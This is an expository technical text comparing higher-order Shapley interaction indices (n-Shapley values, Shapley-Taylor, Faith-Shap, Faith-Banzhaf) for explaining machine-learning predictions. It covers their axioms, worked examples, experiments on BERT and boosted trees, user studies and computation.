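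Tsai and colleagues also object to the numbers for smaller groups, because these don't depend on what happens when other features are known. At order 2, a main effect is just the pure effect. They also find the recursive axiom and interaction distribution less natural than the original Shapley axioms. Their own index, Faith-Shap, replaces both axioms by requiring the numbers to approximate $v$ as well as possible.

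These differences arise only from interactions among more than $n$ features. Under marginal removal, an additive model of order $n$ has no such interactions, so n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all equal the model's components, as Bordt and von Luxburg prove.

### The Taylor series behind the name

Suppose a coin decides for each feature whether we know it, independently of the others and with the same probability $p$. All members of $S$ are known with probability $p^{|S|}$, so the expected value of $v$ is

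$$G(p) = \sum_{S} f_S\, p^{|S|}.$$

At $p = 0$ this is $v(\emptyset)$, and at $p = 1$ it is the prediction. For the example, $G(p) = 3p + p^2 + p^3$. A Taylor expansion around $p = 0$ that stops before order $n$ gives

$$G(1) - G(0) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{G^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-p)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}\, G^{(n)}(p)\, dp.$$

The term for $j$ is the sum of all components of size $j$. These components are the Shapley-Taylor values for groups smaller than $n$. The integral is the remainder, which Shapley-Taylor divides among the groups of size $n$. In the example with $n = 2$, the first term is 3 and the remainder is $\int_0^1 (1-p)(2+6p)\,dp = 2$, the sum of the three pair interactions.

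The variable in the series is the probability of knowing a feature, not the feature's value, so the series does not approximate the model near the input. It is exact when the remainder is included.

For a single group $S$ of size $n$, Dhamdhere and colleagues show that

$$I^n(S) = \int_0^1 n(1-p)^{n-1}\, D_S(p)\, dp,$$

where $D_S(p)$ is the expected discrete derivative of $S$ if we know each other feature with probability $p$. A component of size $t$ contributes $p^{t-n}$ times its value to $D_S(p)$, and the integral turns this into the share $1/\binom{t}{n}$. The Shapley interaction index averages the same derivative with equal weight on every $p$, as Grabisch and Roubens had shown in 1999. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor uses the weight $2(1-p)$ instead, which puts three quarters of the total weight on values of $p$ below one half. Its pair numbers therefore depend mostly on how two features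 interact when we know few of the others.

### Negation in film reviews

Words in a text often interact. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of the word it belongs to. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a convolutional neural network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a word by setting its numerical representation to zero, a form of baseline removal. For the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounts for 0.778 of the total change in the score. In another review, "both" strengthens "inspiring", with an interaction of 0.1.

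They picked these examples from a hundred sentences for being interesting, so the examples show that the index can find a negation, but not how often it does. The exact formula was too slow for whole sentences, so they first used a different attribution method to select the most influential words and then computed interactions only among those. This could miss a word that matters mainly in combination with others.

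Dhamdhere and colleagues also explained a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, replacing missing features with their averages. For most of the influential pairs, the interaction had the opposite sign to the main effects, so two features that each lowered the predicted price lowered it by less together than the sum of their separate effects. They attribute this to correlated features. Since they used baseline removal, the interactions must be in the forest itself, but the forest may have learned them because of the correlation. Once a tree has split on one of two similar features, splitting on the other does little to improve the prediction.

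## Faith-Shap: interactions as the best polynomial fit

n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index both start from discrete derivatives and need a rule for interactions too large to report. Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value: it is the solution of a regression. If we give each feature one number and try to reproduce $v$ by adding these numbers up, then under suitable weights the Shapley values come closest. The same regression can include numbers for pairs and larger groups, and it then also settles how to spread the interactions that are left over.

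### Shapley values as a regression

Suppose we want $v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ to match $v(S)$ for every set $S$. There are $2^d$ sets and only $d$ numbers, so the match can't be perfect unless the features don't interact. We can still require it to be exact for the empty set and the full set, which amounts to efficiency, and keep the squared errors on all other sets small:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

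The answer depends on the weights $\mu(S)$. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) recounts, it is the Shapley value if

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With three players, this gives every set the same weight. In the first three-player game, the Shapley values of 1, 2.5 and 4.5 match the worth of {1} and {2,3} exactly and are 0.5 too high for the other four sets, so the squared errors add up to 1. If player 3 got the whole surplus, the values would be 1, 2 and 5. They would match four sets exactly but be 1 too high for {3} and {1,3}, so the squared errors would add up to 2.

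With more features, very small and very large sets get the most weight. Among ten features, each set of one has a weight of 0.1 and each set of five has 0.0014, a seventieth as much. This is partly because there are 252 sets of five and only ten of one, but the total weight for each size is also lower in the middle, at 0.36 for size 5 compared with 1 for sizes 1 and 9.

The sum of the $\phi_i$ is fixed, so the regression only has to determine the differences between them. A set helps to compare features $i$ and $j$ if it contains one but not the other. With ten features, more than half of the sets of five do this for any given pair, but only two of the ten single-feature sets do. The weights compensate exactly for this imbalance, so that at every size the sets that contain $i$ but not $j$ have a combined weight of $1/d$. Every set size therefore counts equally in the comparison, just as every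 order of arrival passes through each size once.

If the weights depend only on the size of $S$, we can also derive them by solving the regression. The coefficient of $v(S)$ in $\phi_i$ is then proportional to $\mu(S)(d-|S|)$ when $S$ contains $i$. In Shapley's formula, this coefficient is $1/\bigl(|S|\binom{d}{|S|}\bigr)$, the chance that, in a random order, the members of $S$ arrive first and $i$ comes last among them. Setting the two proportional to each other gives the weights above, up to a constant that doesn't affect the solution.

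*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Kernel SHAP runs this regression on a sample of sets.

### Adding pairs and larger groups

Tsai and colleagues keep the regression and add a number $E_T$ for every group $T$ of up to $n$ features:

$$\min_{E} \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le n} E_T\Bigr)^2.$$

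If $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is known and 0 when it isn't, the inner sum is a polynomial in the $z_i$. For two features and order 2, it is $E_\emptyset + E_1z_1 + E_2z_2 + E_{12}z_1z_2$. The explanation order is the degree of the polynomial. All weights must be positive. The empty and full sets may have infinite weight, in which case the fit must be exact there.

Their main theorem is that exactly one index of this kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Its weights are the Shapley weights above, with infinite weight on the empty and full sets. They call this index Faith-Shap, short for the faithful Shapley interaction index. At order 1, it is the ordinary Shapley value.

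Requiring a best fit rules out the index that gives each feature its Shapley value and every larger group zero, because nonzero values for pairs could bring the sums closer to $v$.

The linearity axiom holds for any weights, because the solution of a least-squares problem is always linear in the values we fit. Symmetry holds exactly when the weights depend only on the size of the set. Efficiency requires the infinite weights, because with finite ones the regression would allow an error on the full prediction if that made the errors elsewhere smaller.

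The dummy axiom is the difficult one. Suppose one feature never changes $v$, so every set of the other features has the same worth with and without it. If all numbers involving this dummy are zero, the errors are the same too, so we can merge each such pair of sets and add their weights. The merged problem should be the one we would have set up without the dummy. For example, with four features, the weights for sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. After merging to three features, a single feature gets $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$ and a pair gets $1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8$. These are equal, as the weights for three features should be. Tsai and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features, and that a nonzero number for the dummy would not improve the fit.

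Uniqueness is easier to prove. The same weighting must work at every order, including order 1, where only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms. We have already seen that no other weights produce it.

### The closed form

Nobody has to run the regression to see what it does to a component. Writing $s$ for the size of $S$ and $u$ for the size of $U$, the solution is

$$E_S = f_S + (-1)^{n-s}\,\frac{s}{n+s}\binom{n}{s} \sum_{U \supset S,\; u > n} \frac{\binom{u-1}{n}}{\binom{u+n-1}{n+s}}\, f_U.$$

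Faith-Shap gives a group all of its own component and a share of every interaction that contains the group and has more than $n$ features. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) treats the sum of these shares as a correction term. This term is zero if $v$ has no interactions above order $n$, and the polynomial then fits $v$ perfectly.

At order 2, the shares are simple. An interaction among $u > 2$ features gives each pair inside it

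$$\frac{6}{u(u+1)} \qquad\text{and each single feature}\qquad -\frac{2(u-2)}{u(u+1)}.$$

For three features, these are 1/2 and −1/6, the same as for n-Shapley values. The two indices differ when four or more features interact. In Faith-Shap of order 2, a single interaction of size 1 changes a main effect by at most 0.2, but the changes from many interactions can add up.

For groups of the full size $n$, Faith-Shap averages the expected discrete derivative $D_S(p)$ over $p$, the probability that the coin makes each feature known. The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor also average over $p$, but Faith-Shap uses a weight proportional to $p^{n-1}(1-p)^{n-1}$. At order 2 the weight is $6p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half, so a Faith-Shap pair number depends mainly on how two features interact when we know about half of the others. This is consistent with the regression's emphasis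 on small and large sets. The regression weights determine how heavily each error counts, while the pair number describes how the fitted curve bends, which depends on its whole course between the two ends.

### Four features that only work together

Take four features with $v = 1$ if all four are known and $v = 0$ otherwise. This game has a single component, the four-way interaction, and we want to explain it at order 2. By symmetry, all main effects have the same value $a$ and all pairs the same value $b$. There are four features and six pairs, so efficiency requires

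$$4a + 6b = 1.$$

The polynomial predicts $a$ for a set of one feature, $2a + b$ for two, and $3a + 3b$ for three. The true value is 0 each time, so the predictions are the errors. Up to a constant factor, the total weights of the three sizes are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3, and we have to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{3}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(2a+b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(3a+3b)^2.$$

Substituting $b = (1-4a)/6$ turns this into

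$$\tfrac{1}{3}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{144}(1+8a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}(1+2a)^2.$$

Its derivative is $(20a + 4)/9$, which is zero at $a = -1/5$, so $b = 3/10$. The closed form gives the same numbers.

A main effect of −0.2 looks wrong because knowing one feature never lowers $v$. The table compares the fit with two others that also satisfy efficiency.

| Features known | True $v$ | Main effects only ($a = 0.25$) | Pairs only ($b = 0.17$) | Faith-Shap |
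|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted error | | 0.271 | 0.090 | 0.046 |

The true $v$ stays at 0 until the last feature is known, then jumps to 1. At order 2, the prediction is a parabola in the number of known features, and it must match $v$ at both ends. To stay low at three features, the parabola has to bend so sharply that it first dips below 0. The main effect is the height of the curve at one feature, so it is negative. The pairs-only fit, which Shapley-Taylor gives, is exact for single features but has an error of 0.5 at three.

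So the coefficient −0.2 makes sense only together with the 0.3 for each pair. If we split each pair's 0.3 equally between its two features, each feature gets $-0.2 + 3 \times 0.15 = 0.25$, its Shapley value. The main effect also changes sign with the explanation order. It is 0.25, −0.2, 0.05 and 0 at orders 1 to 4. Readers should therefore check a different order before taking a negative Faith-Shap main effect as evidence that a feature lowers the prediction.

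### What the fit is faithful to

"Faithful" here means close to $v$ over sets of known features for one input, not close to the model $f$ near that input. For example, at the input $(2,2)$ with a baseline of 0, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2^2/4$ both return 4 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. Faith-Shap therefore reports a pair interaction of 4 and no main effects for both models, and the fit is perfect in each case. But when $x_1$ rises slightly above 2, the second model's output grows twice as fast as the first's.

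The best fit over sets can still be far off for some of them. Tsai and colleagues consider a team of 11 people in which anyone working alone produces nothing. In any larger team, each member contributes 1, and friction between each pair of members reduces the output by 0.1. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the example. The polynomial is within 0.14 of the true output for every team of two or more, but for a single person it predicts 0.95 instead of 0.

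Tsai and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they think a main effect should reflect what a person adds to larger teams. Shapley-Taylor sets the main effects to 0 and then has to give each pair a positive number to reach the total, which hides the friction. Their preference is reasonable for a reader who wants a summary of the whole game. A reader who wants to know what one person achieves alone still needs $v(\{i\})$, which no Faith-Shap number at order 2 provides.

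Kim and Lee call Faith-Shap the principled choice when the fidelity of an explanation matters. That holds for the Shapley weights, but with other weights, different coefficients fit best. Goodness of fit does not determine which sets of features a user cares about. The Shapley weights come from the axioms, mostly dummy and efficiency.

The best fit also can't recover interactions that the polynomial has no terms for. Enouen and Liu extend their theorem about Shapley values to show that Faith-Shap of order $n$ can answer every question about a class of functions only if no function in the class has interactions among more than $n$ features. As before, they define interactions by conditional removal.

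### Equal weights and Faith-Banzhaf

An alternative is to give all $2^d$ sets the same weight, including the empty and full ones. At order 1, this produces the Banzhaf value, which is the unweighted average of what a feature adds to each set of the other features. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* credits Hammer and Holzman with this result and Grabisch and colleagues with the solution for higher orders. Tsai and colleagues call the general version Faith-Banzhaf.

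Faith-Banzhaf satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy, but among finite weightings, so does a whole family of best-fit indices with two free parameters. Tsai and colleagues prove that with at least three features, Faith-Banzhaf is the only best-fit index that satisfies these axioms and a condition on merging features. If two features are always present or absent together, so that we can treat them as one, the merged feature's value must equal the sum of their separate values. A similar condition applies to the highest-order interaction values for larger groups.

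This condition replaces efficiency. In the four-feature game at order 2, Faith-Banzhaf gives each feature −0.25, each pair 0.25 and the empty set 0.19. The polynomial therefore gives 0.69 when all four features are known, although the true value is 1. The full set is just one of the 16 sets the regression fits, and with ten features it would be one of 1,024. An explanation of a particular prediction can therefore be far off at that prediction, which is hard to justify to the person the prediction is about. Equal weights are still a natural choice for describing how $v$ behaves on a typical set of known features.

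### Experiments on film reviews and bank customers

In experiments published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Tsai and colleagues explained two models. One was a version of the language model BERT that rates film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was a set of boosted trees that makes predictions from a Portuguese bank's marketing data. BERT received only the first two sentences of each review and was right 82 percent of the time. The boosted trees used 17 features and were right 90.5 percent of the time.

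The first question was how many evaluations of $v$ one needs for good estimates at order 2. For BERT, they chose 50 texts of 15 words and removed words by deleting them. With so few features they could evaluate every set, which gave them exact values for comparison. They then counted the evaluations until the average squared error of the pair numbers fell below 0.001:

| Index | Film reviews | Bank data |
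|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap needed about a third as many evaluations as Shapley-Taylor on the reviews and an eighth as many on the bank data. But Faith-Shap was estimated by a regression with a penalty that pushes small values towards zero, and the other two indices by sampling random orders, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the index from that of the estimation method. The penalty helps when most pairs hardly interact. The error limit was also the same for all three indices, although their values for pairs can differ in size. The results support the regression as an efficient way to estimate Faith-Shap. Later algorithms compute the exact values for up to 20 features.

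The second part covers individual reviews, using 4,000 sampled sets for each. One review begins "I have Never forgot this movie", and BERT gives it a 99 percent probability of being positive. "Never" has a main effect of −0.16 and "forgot" −0.25, but their interaction is +0.82, so together the two words add 0.40 to the predicted probability, a reversal that single-word Shapley values would not show.

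In another review, the writer rented a film about the history of Texas and "got a headache instead". The main effects are −0.21 for "headache" and −0.32 for "instead", and their interaction is +0.25. Tsai and colleagues attribute the positive sign to overlap, since the two words together lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. The scale probably contributes too, because they explained the predicted probability instead of the log-odds. That probability is under 3 percent for this review and can't fall below zero.

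These reviews are examples that the researchers found interesting, so they don't show how often Faith-Shap finds meaningful phrases. The exact interaction values are also uncertain. For the words "only good" in a negative review, the paper lists −0.375 in one table and −0.243 in another. Three of the other four highlighted pairs have similar discrepancies, though the signs agree in every case.

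## What the indices report for the same model, and what they still hide

n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap use different rules to divide interactions that are too large to report. If a model has no interactions above the explanation order, the rules have nothing to divide, and all three indices report the same numbers.

### When the indices agree

Bordt and von Luxburg first show that each of the three indices gives a group $S$ of up to $n$ features a number of the form

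$$f_S + \sum_{U \supset S,\; |U| > n} w_{S,U}\, f_U,$$

where the weights $w_{S,U}$ depend on the index. The group's own component counts in full, and another component can only enter if it involves more than $n$ features.

They then show that an additive model of order $n$ has no such components under marginal removal. None of its terms uses every feature in a set of more than $n$, so the contributions of each term cancel in pairs, as in the recovery proof for single features, and only $f_S$ remains. The same holds for conditional removal if the features are independent. If the explanation order exceeds the model's order, the extra groups get zero.

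The proof works for any index of this form, but not for the Shapley interaction index, whose value for a single feature includes half of every pair component that involves the feature.

The indices return the decomposition determined by the removal method, which may differ from the one the modeller wrote down. Suppose the modeller wrote $-x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2)$, and the features are independent with mean zero. At order 2, all three indices return $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. The main effect of $x_1$ has a slope of 1, while the modeller's own term has a slope of −1. Someone who compares the explanation with the model's printed curves might conclude that one of them is wrong, although both add up to the same predictions. In a model without interactions, the two sets of curves can differ only by vertical shifts.

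If two indices of the same order disagree, $v$ must contain interactions above that order, but these can come from the data even when the model is additive. An example is the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where the features are standard normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Under conditional removal, $v$ is 2 with one feature known, 8/3 with two and 3 with all three. The three-way component is therefore $3 - 3 \times \tfrac{8}{3} + 3 \times 2 = 1$. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor assigns 2 to each feature and −1 to each pair, while the other two indices assign 1.83 and −0.83. Under marginal removal, all three indices assign 1 to each feature and 0 to each pair.

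Agreement between the indices is weaker evidence, because the effects of several large interactions can cancel out. With only three features, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap of order 2 are always the same.

### One interaction among four features

The simplest case of disagreement is the game that pays 1 if all four features are known and 0 otherwise. At order 2, the indices report:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total | Weighted error |
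|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.090 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.049 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 | 0.046 |

The last column uses the weights from the Faith-Shap regression, so Faith-Shap has to rank first. n-Shapley values rank close behind, although they weren't designed to fit $v$.

That closeness doesn't last as interactions involve more features. Enouen and Liu list the shares for interactions of up to 20 features. For a 20-way interaction with value 1, n-Shapley values of order 2 assign −9 in total to the features and +10 to the pairs. Both totals keep growing in magnitude as the interaction involves more features. Faith-Shap assigns −1.7 to the features and +2.7 to the pairs, and its totals never go beyond −2 and +3. In n-Shapley values, a single positive interaction among many features can therefore look like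 large negative main effects combined with even larger positive pairwise effects.

The fit also gets worse. In a game where ten features are worth 1 together and any smaller subset is worth 0, adding up the n-Shapley values for four known features gives −0.93 instead of 0. The largest error is 0.65 for Faith-Shap and 0.8 for Shapley-Taylor, in both cases with nine features known.

### A product of three features

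Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with the Shapley interaction index on the function

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3,$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. They expect main effects of 1 and an equal division of $c$ among the three pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives exactly this, 1 for each feature and $c/3$ for each pair. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give $1 - c/6$ and $c/2$.

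The paper prints $1 - c/3$ for the main effect that goes with the Shapley interaction index, but the correct value is $1 - c/6$. Following the paper's method, we start from the Shapley value, $1 + c/3$, and subtract half of each of the feature's two pairwise interaction values, $c/2$ in total. With the printed value, the main effects and pairwise values would add up to $3 + c/2$ instead of $3 + c$.

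The main effect therefore turns negative when $c$ exceeds 6, not 3, but the objection still holds. At $c = 12$, each feature adds 1 on its own, yet its main effect is −1 under both n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap.

Shapley-Taylor reports correct main effects, but at $c = 12$ it also reports 4 for each pair, although two features don't interact without the third. If we add up the reported numbers to predict $v$ for two known features, we get 6 from Shapley-Taylor and 4 from the others, while the true value is 2. Over all sets of one or two features, the squared errors add up to 48 for Shapley-Taylor and 24 for the others.

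The example can't settle which index is better. Expecting the main effects to stay at 1 while the pairs absorb $c$ restates the interaction distribution axiom, so a reader who doesn't already accept the axiom has little reason to expect this.

### Majority votes

In the other test case of Dhamdhere and colleagues, $v$ is 1 if at least half of the features are known, which means at least two out of three, and 0 otherwise. The discrete derivative of a pair is 1 if the third feature is unknown, because knowing both features then raises $v$ to 1, while knowing only one leaves it at 0. If the third is known, either feature of the pair is enough to raise $v$ to 1 and adding the other changes nothing, so the derivative is −1. The Shapley interaction index is the equally weighted average of the two cases, which is 0.

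The same thing happens with more features. Let $v_k$ be the worth of any $k$ known features. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player, who is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, and so on up to $d-2$ other features. The index of a pair is therefore

$$\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{t=0}^{d-2}\bigl(v_{t+2} - 2v_{t+1} + v_t\bigr) = \frac{(v_d - v_{d-1}) - (v_1 - v_0)}{d-1}.$$

Almost everything in the sum cancels, leaving the difference between what the last feature adds and what the first one adds. In a majority vote among three or more features, neither adds anything, so every pair gets zero, whatever the features in between add.

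Dhamdhere and colleagues find this result unexpected, since it takes two of the three voters to win. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor attributes the vote entirely to interactions, giving each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, so they show no interaction.

The components are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three together. Shapley-Taylor gives the correct 0 for each feature, but it gives each pair 1/3 because it adds a third of the −2 to the pair's true component of 1. The true value steps from 0 with one known feature to 1 with two. The other two indices fit the best straight line through this step, so they predict 1/3 and 2/3. Their squared error is again half that of Shapley-Taylor.

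The paper also calls the three-way Shapley interaction index of −2 non-intuitive, but the order-3 Shapley-Taylor index is −2 as well, because that is the value of the three-way component. The three pairs contribute 3 in total, so the three-way component must be −2 for the vote to be worth 1. The paper's objection to the sum of the Shapley interaction indices over all groups is better. As the number of features increases, this sum grows without limit in magnitude and alternates in sign, although the vote is never worth more than 1. All three efficient indices avoid this problem.

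### A team of eleven

Tsai and colleagues built their main example to show the opposite weakness. It again uses the team of 11 whose members produce nothing alone and each contribute 1 to any larger team. If friction between each pair reduces output by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the full team produces $11 - 0.2 \times 55 = 0$, but a team of five or six produces 3. The table shows each index's values at order 2 and what they add up to for teams of different sizes.

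| | Each person | Each pair | Team of 1 | Team of 2 | Team of 5 | Team of 10 | Team of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | | | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.19 | 0.95 | 1.72 | 2.86 | 0.95 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives this team the same values as one that never produces anything. A person alone produces 0, so the main effects are 0. The pair effects must then add up to the full team's output, which is also 0, and they are equal by symmetry, so each is 0. For teams of two or more, n-Shapley values give the right pattern at half the true output. Faith-Shap is close to the true output except for a single person.

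Faith-Shap clearly describes this game best overall, but only Shapley-Taylor reports that one person alone achieves nothing.

Tsai and colleagues say this game has order 2. If it did, all three indices would return 1 for each person and −0.2 for each pair. But the rule that one person alone produces nothing creates interactions of every size. The components are 0 for a person, 1.8 for a pair, −3 for three people, 4 for four, −5 for five, and so on to −11 for the whole team. These 2,047 numbers describe the game exactly, but the approximate description is easier to understand, because hardly anyone could work out the two sentences that define the game from the full list.

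In their second example, 11 family members each consider running a wind turbine. A turbine earns 3, and $x$ turbines cost $x + 2\log(x+1)$ to build, except that a single one is free because the family already owns it. One member earns 3, but two members together earn only 1.8. From the third member on, each adds more than the one before because each additional turbine costs less to build.

At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each person 1.20 and each pair 0.07. Shapley-Taylor gives 3 and −0.29, and n-Shapley values give 2.14 and −0.12. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction because the gains from new members rise. They do rise from the second member on, but the second member earns the family 4.2 less than the first. A single number for all pairs can't show both patterns, so the negative values reflect the drop at the second member and Faith-Shap's positive value reflects the rising gains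 in larger groups.

### The question behind each index

These examples favour the indices whose designers chose them, which is a reason to read them as illustrations of what each index is for.

Below the top order, the Shapley-Taylor index measures what a feature or group contributes when nothing else is known. It suits a reader who cares most about main effects and has a meaningful reference point, such as a sentence with all its words removed.

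Faith-Shap gives the short formula that best reproduces $v$ over all sets of known features. It suits someone who will add the numbers up, for instance to estimate what a model would predict if several sensors failed.

n-Shapley values answer the question of how an ordinary Shapley value divides into a feature's own part and its shares of interactions. The other two indices allow such a division too, so the main advantage of n-Shapley values is continuity with the SHAP interaction values that many people already use. For large interactions, the growing negative main effects are a good reason to prefer one of the other two.

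A reader who doesn't know which question to ask can compute two of the indices at the same order. If they differ noticeably, the order is too low to describe $v$ well, and choosing between the indices won't fix that.

### What stays hidden at any order

At order 2, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values are the same for a majority vote among three features as for a sum in which each feature adds 1/3. Yet once two features are known, the third adds nothing to the vote but still adds 1/3 to the sum. Shapley-Taylor gives these two games different values, but it gives the vote the same values as a game in which each pair adds 1/3 and there are no other effects.

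Enouen and Liu proved a general limit, that Faith-Shap values of order $k$ are enough to answer every question about a class of functions if and only if no function in the class has interactions among more than $k$ features, as defined by conditional removal. As shown above, without larger interactions the reported values are the components, which add up to the function. When a function has larger interactions, the index distributes their effects among smaller groups, so a function without them can produce the same values.

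The paper proves the case $k = 1$ and extends it to higher orders by analogy. As before, the class has to be rich enough to contain the function that causes the confusion. The theorem also doesn't measure how much information the indices lose. A class whose three-way interactions are tiny fails the condition at order 2 just as a class of majority votes does, even though the indices lose almost no information about the functions with tiny interactions.

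Raising the order removes the problem in principle, but the explanation quickly becomes too long to read. With 20 features, it has 20 numbers at order 1, 210 at order 2, 1,350 at order 3, 6,195 at order 4 and more than a million at order 20. Readers also cannot safely skip the small entries. In the components that Bordt and von Luxburg print for a nearest-neighbour prediction of commuting time, the largest main effect is about 0.25 and many five-way terms are around 0.001. But ten features form 252 groups of five, so together these terms may matter.

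In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) divide the features into non-overlapping groups of strongly interacting features and explain the prediction as a sum with one term per group, so there are never more terms than features. To choose a grouping, they weigh how well the sum represents the model against how complex the sum is, and they use a statistical test to discard groupings that rely on spurious interactions. They report that their explanations are more accurate than SHAP and easier to interpret than the full list of n-Shapley values.

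Grouping features can also hide information about their interactions. If income interacts with both loan size and location, but loan size and location don't interact with each other, the method must either put all three in one group or separate two features that interact. If it groups all three, the reader learns that they belong together but not which pairs interact.

### Whether people can use interaction explanations

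*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) cites earlier work in which domain experts preferred to see interactions, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. It is less clear whether people understand the interactions they are shown.

In an early study, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people, recruited online without regard to technical skill, a small decision tree that predicts disease risk from fever and cough. The participants divided the credit for a prediction between the two symptoms however they liked. Equal division, which SHAP uses, was the most common choice. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer still gave more to cough. This supports equal shares as an intuitive convention for two features, but it doesn't show that people who see only the two shares can tell that the symptoms interact.

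People without technical training seem to find interaction plots difficult. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two interacting features. One participant used such a plot as intended, to look up the risk of diabetes for a given age and body weight. Others wanted to choose the pairs of features themselves, and the paper suggests software should propose the pairs that interact most.

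FINCH, a tool for machine-learning experts, plots the average prediction against one feature and then adds other features one at a time. For bike rentals, it starts with a curve over the hours of the day, then restricts the data to weekends, and then to weekends in winter. An optional display separates each change into the new feature's main effect and its interaction with the earlier ones. Kleinau and colleagues also ran a study with such experts and present the results as evidence that the tool is helpful and usable.

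Users' impressions can be weak evidence of understanding, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found for simpler explanations that only highlight individual features. The study asked people to predict an AI's decisions using explanations that varied in correctness. People did worse when the explanations were only 70 or 55 percent correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only some predicted well, and several of those named the wrong feature when asked for the rule. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then mainly among those who predicted well.

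Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) report in *How does this interaction affect me?* that their method's explanations of interactions are significantly more interpretable than those of comparable methods. Their evidence comes from experiments on standard annotation labels. Such experiments can show that a method picks out sensible groups, but not that readers can use the explanations.

None of these studies had people work with n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap. A direct test would give one group ordinary Shapley values and each other group one of the order-2 indices, then have everyone predict the model's output if two features changed at once. Until someone runs such a test, the case for preferring one index over another rests on mathematics and examples like the ones above.

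## Computing components and interaction indices

All the indices start from the same table of values $v(S)$, one for each set $S$ of features. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, and as many components. Under marginal removal, each $v(S)$ is an average over many rows of data. With 5,000 rows, filling the table for one prediction takes about 5 million model runs for 10 features and about 5 billion for 20.

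Turning a finished table into components is cheap by comparison. One goes through the features in turn and, for every set that contains the feature, subtracts the current entry for the same set without it. In the first three-player game this gives:

| | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| After player 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
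| After player 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After player 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row contains the components. With 20 features, the procedure needs about 10 million subtractions, while applying the inclusion-exclusion formula to each set separately would involve 3.5 billion terms. So the bottleneck is the model runs, and most shortcuts are meant to avoid them by using something else we know or assume about $v$.

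### Splitting a model tree by tree

Boosted trees are sums of many small trees, and the inclusion-exclusion formula is linear in $v$, so we can decompose each tree separately and add up the components that belong to the same set of features. Hiabu and colleagues use this to compute the marginal identification exactly. Given a trained ensemble and the data, their method returns every component as a function that one can plot.

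In their example, one tree splits on features 1 and 2 and another on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as a single function of five features requires $2^5 - 1 = 31$ averages, some of them over all five features. Decomposing each tree separately requires only $3 + 7 = 10$, over at most three features. Both approaches give the same components. Both trees have a depth of two, so each leaf depends on at most two features, and the tree on three features therefore has no three-way component.

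The saving disappears when the trees are deep, since a single tree that uses 14 features needs 16,383 averages. There is also no saving for a model that isn't a sum of small pieces, such as a typical neural network.

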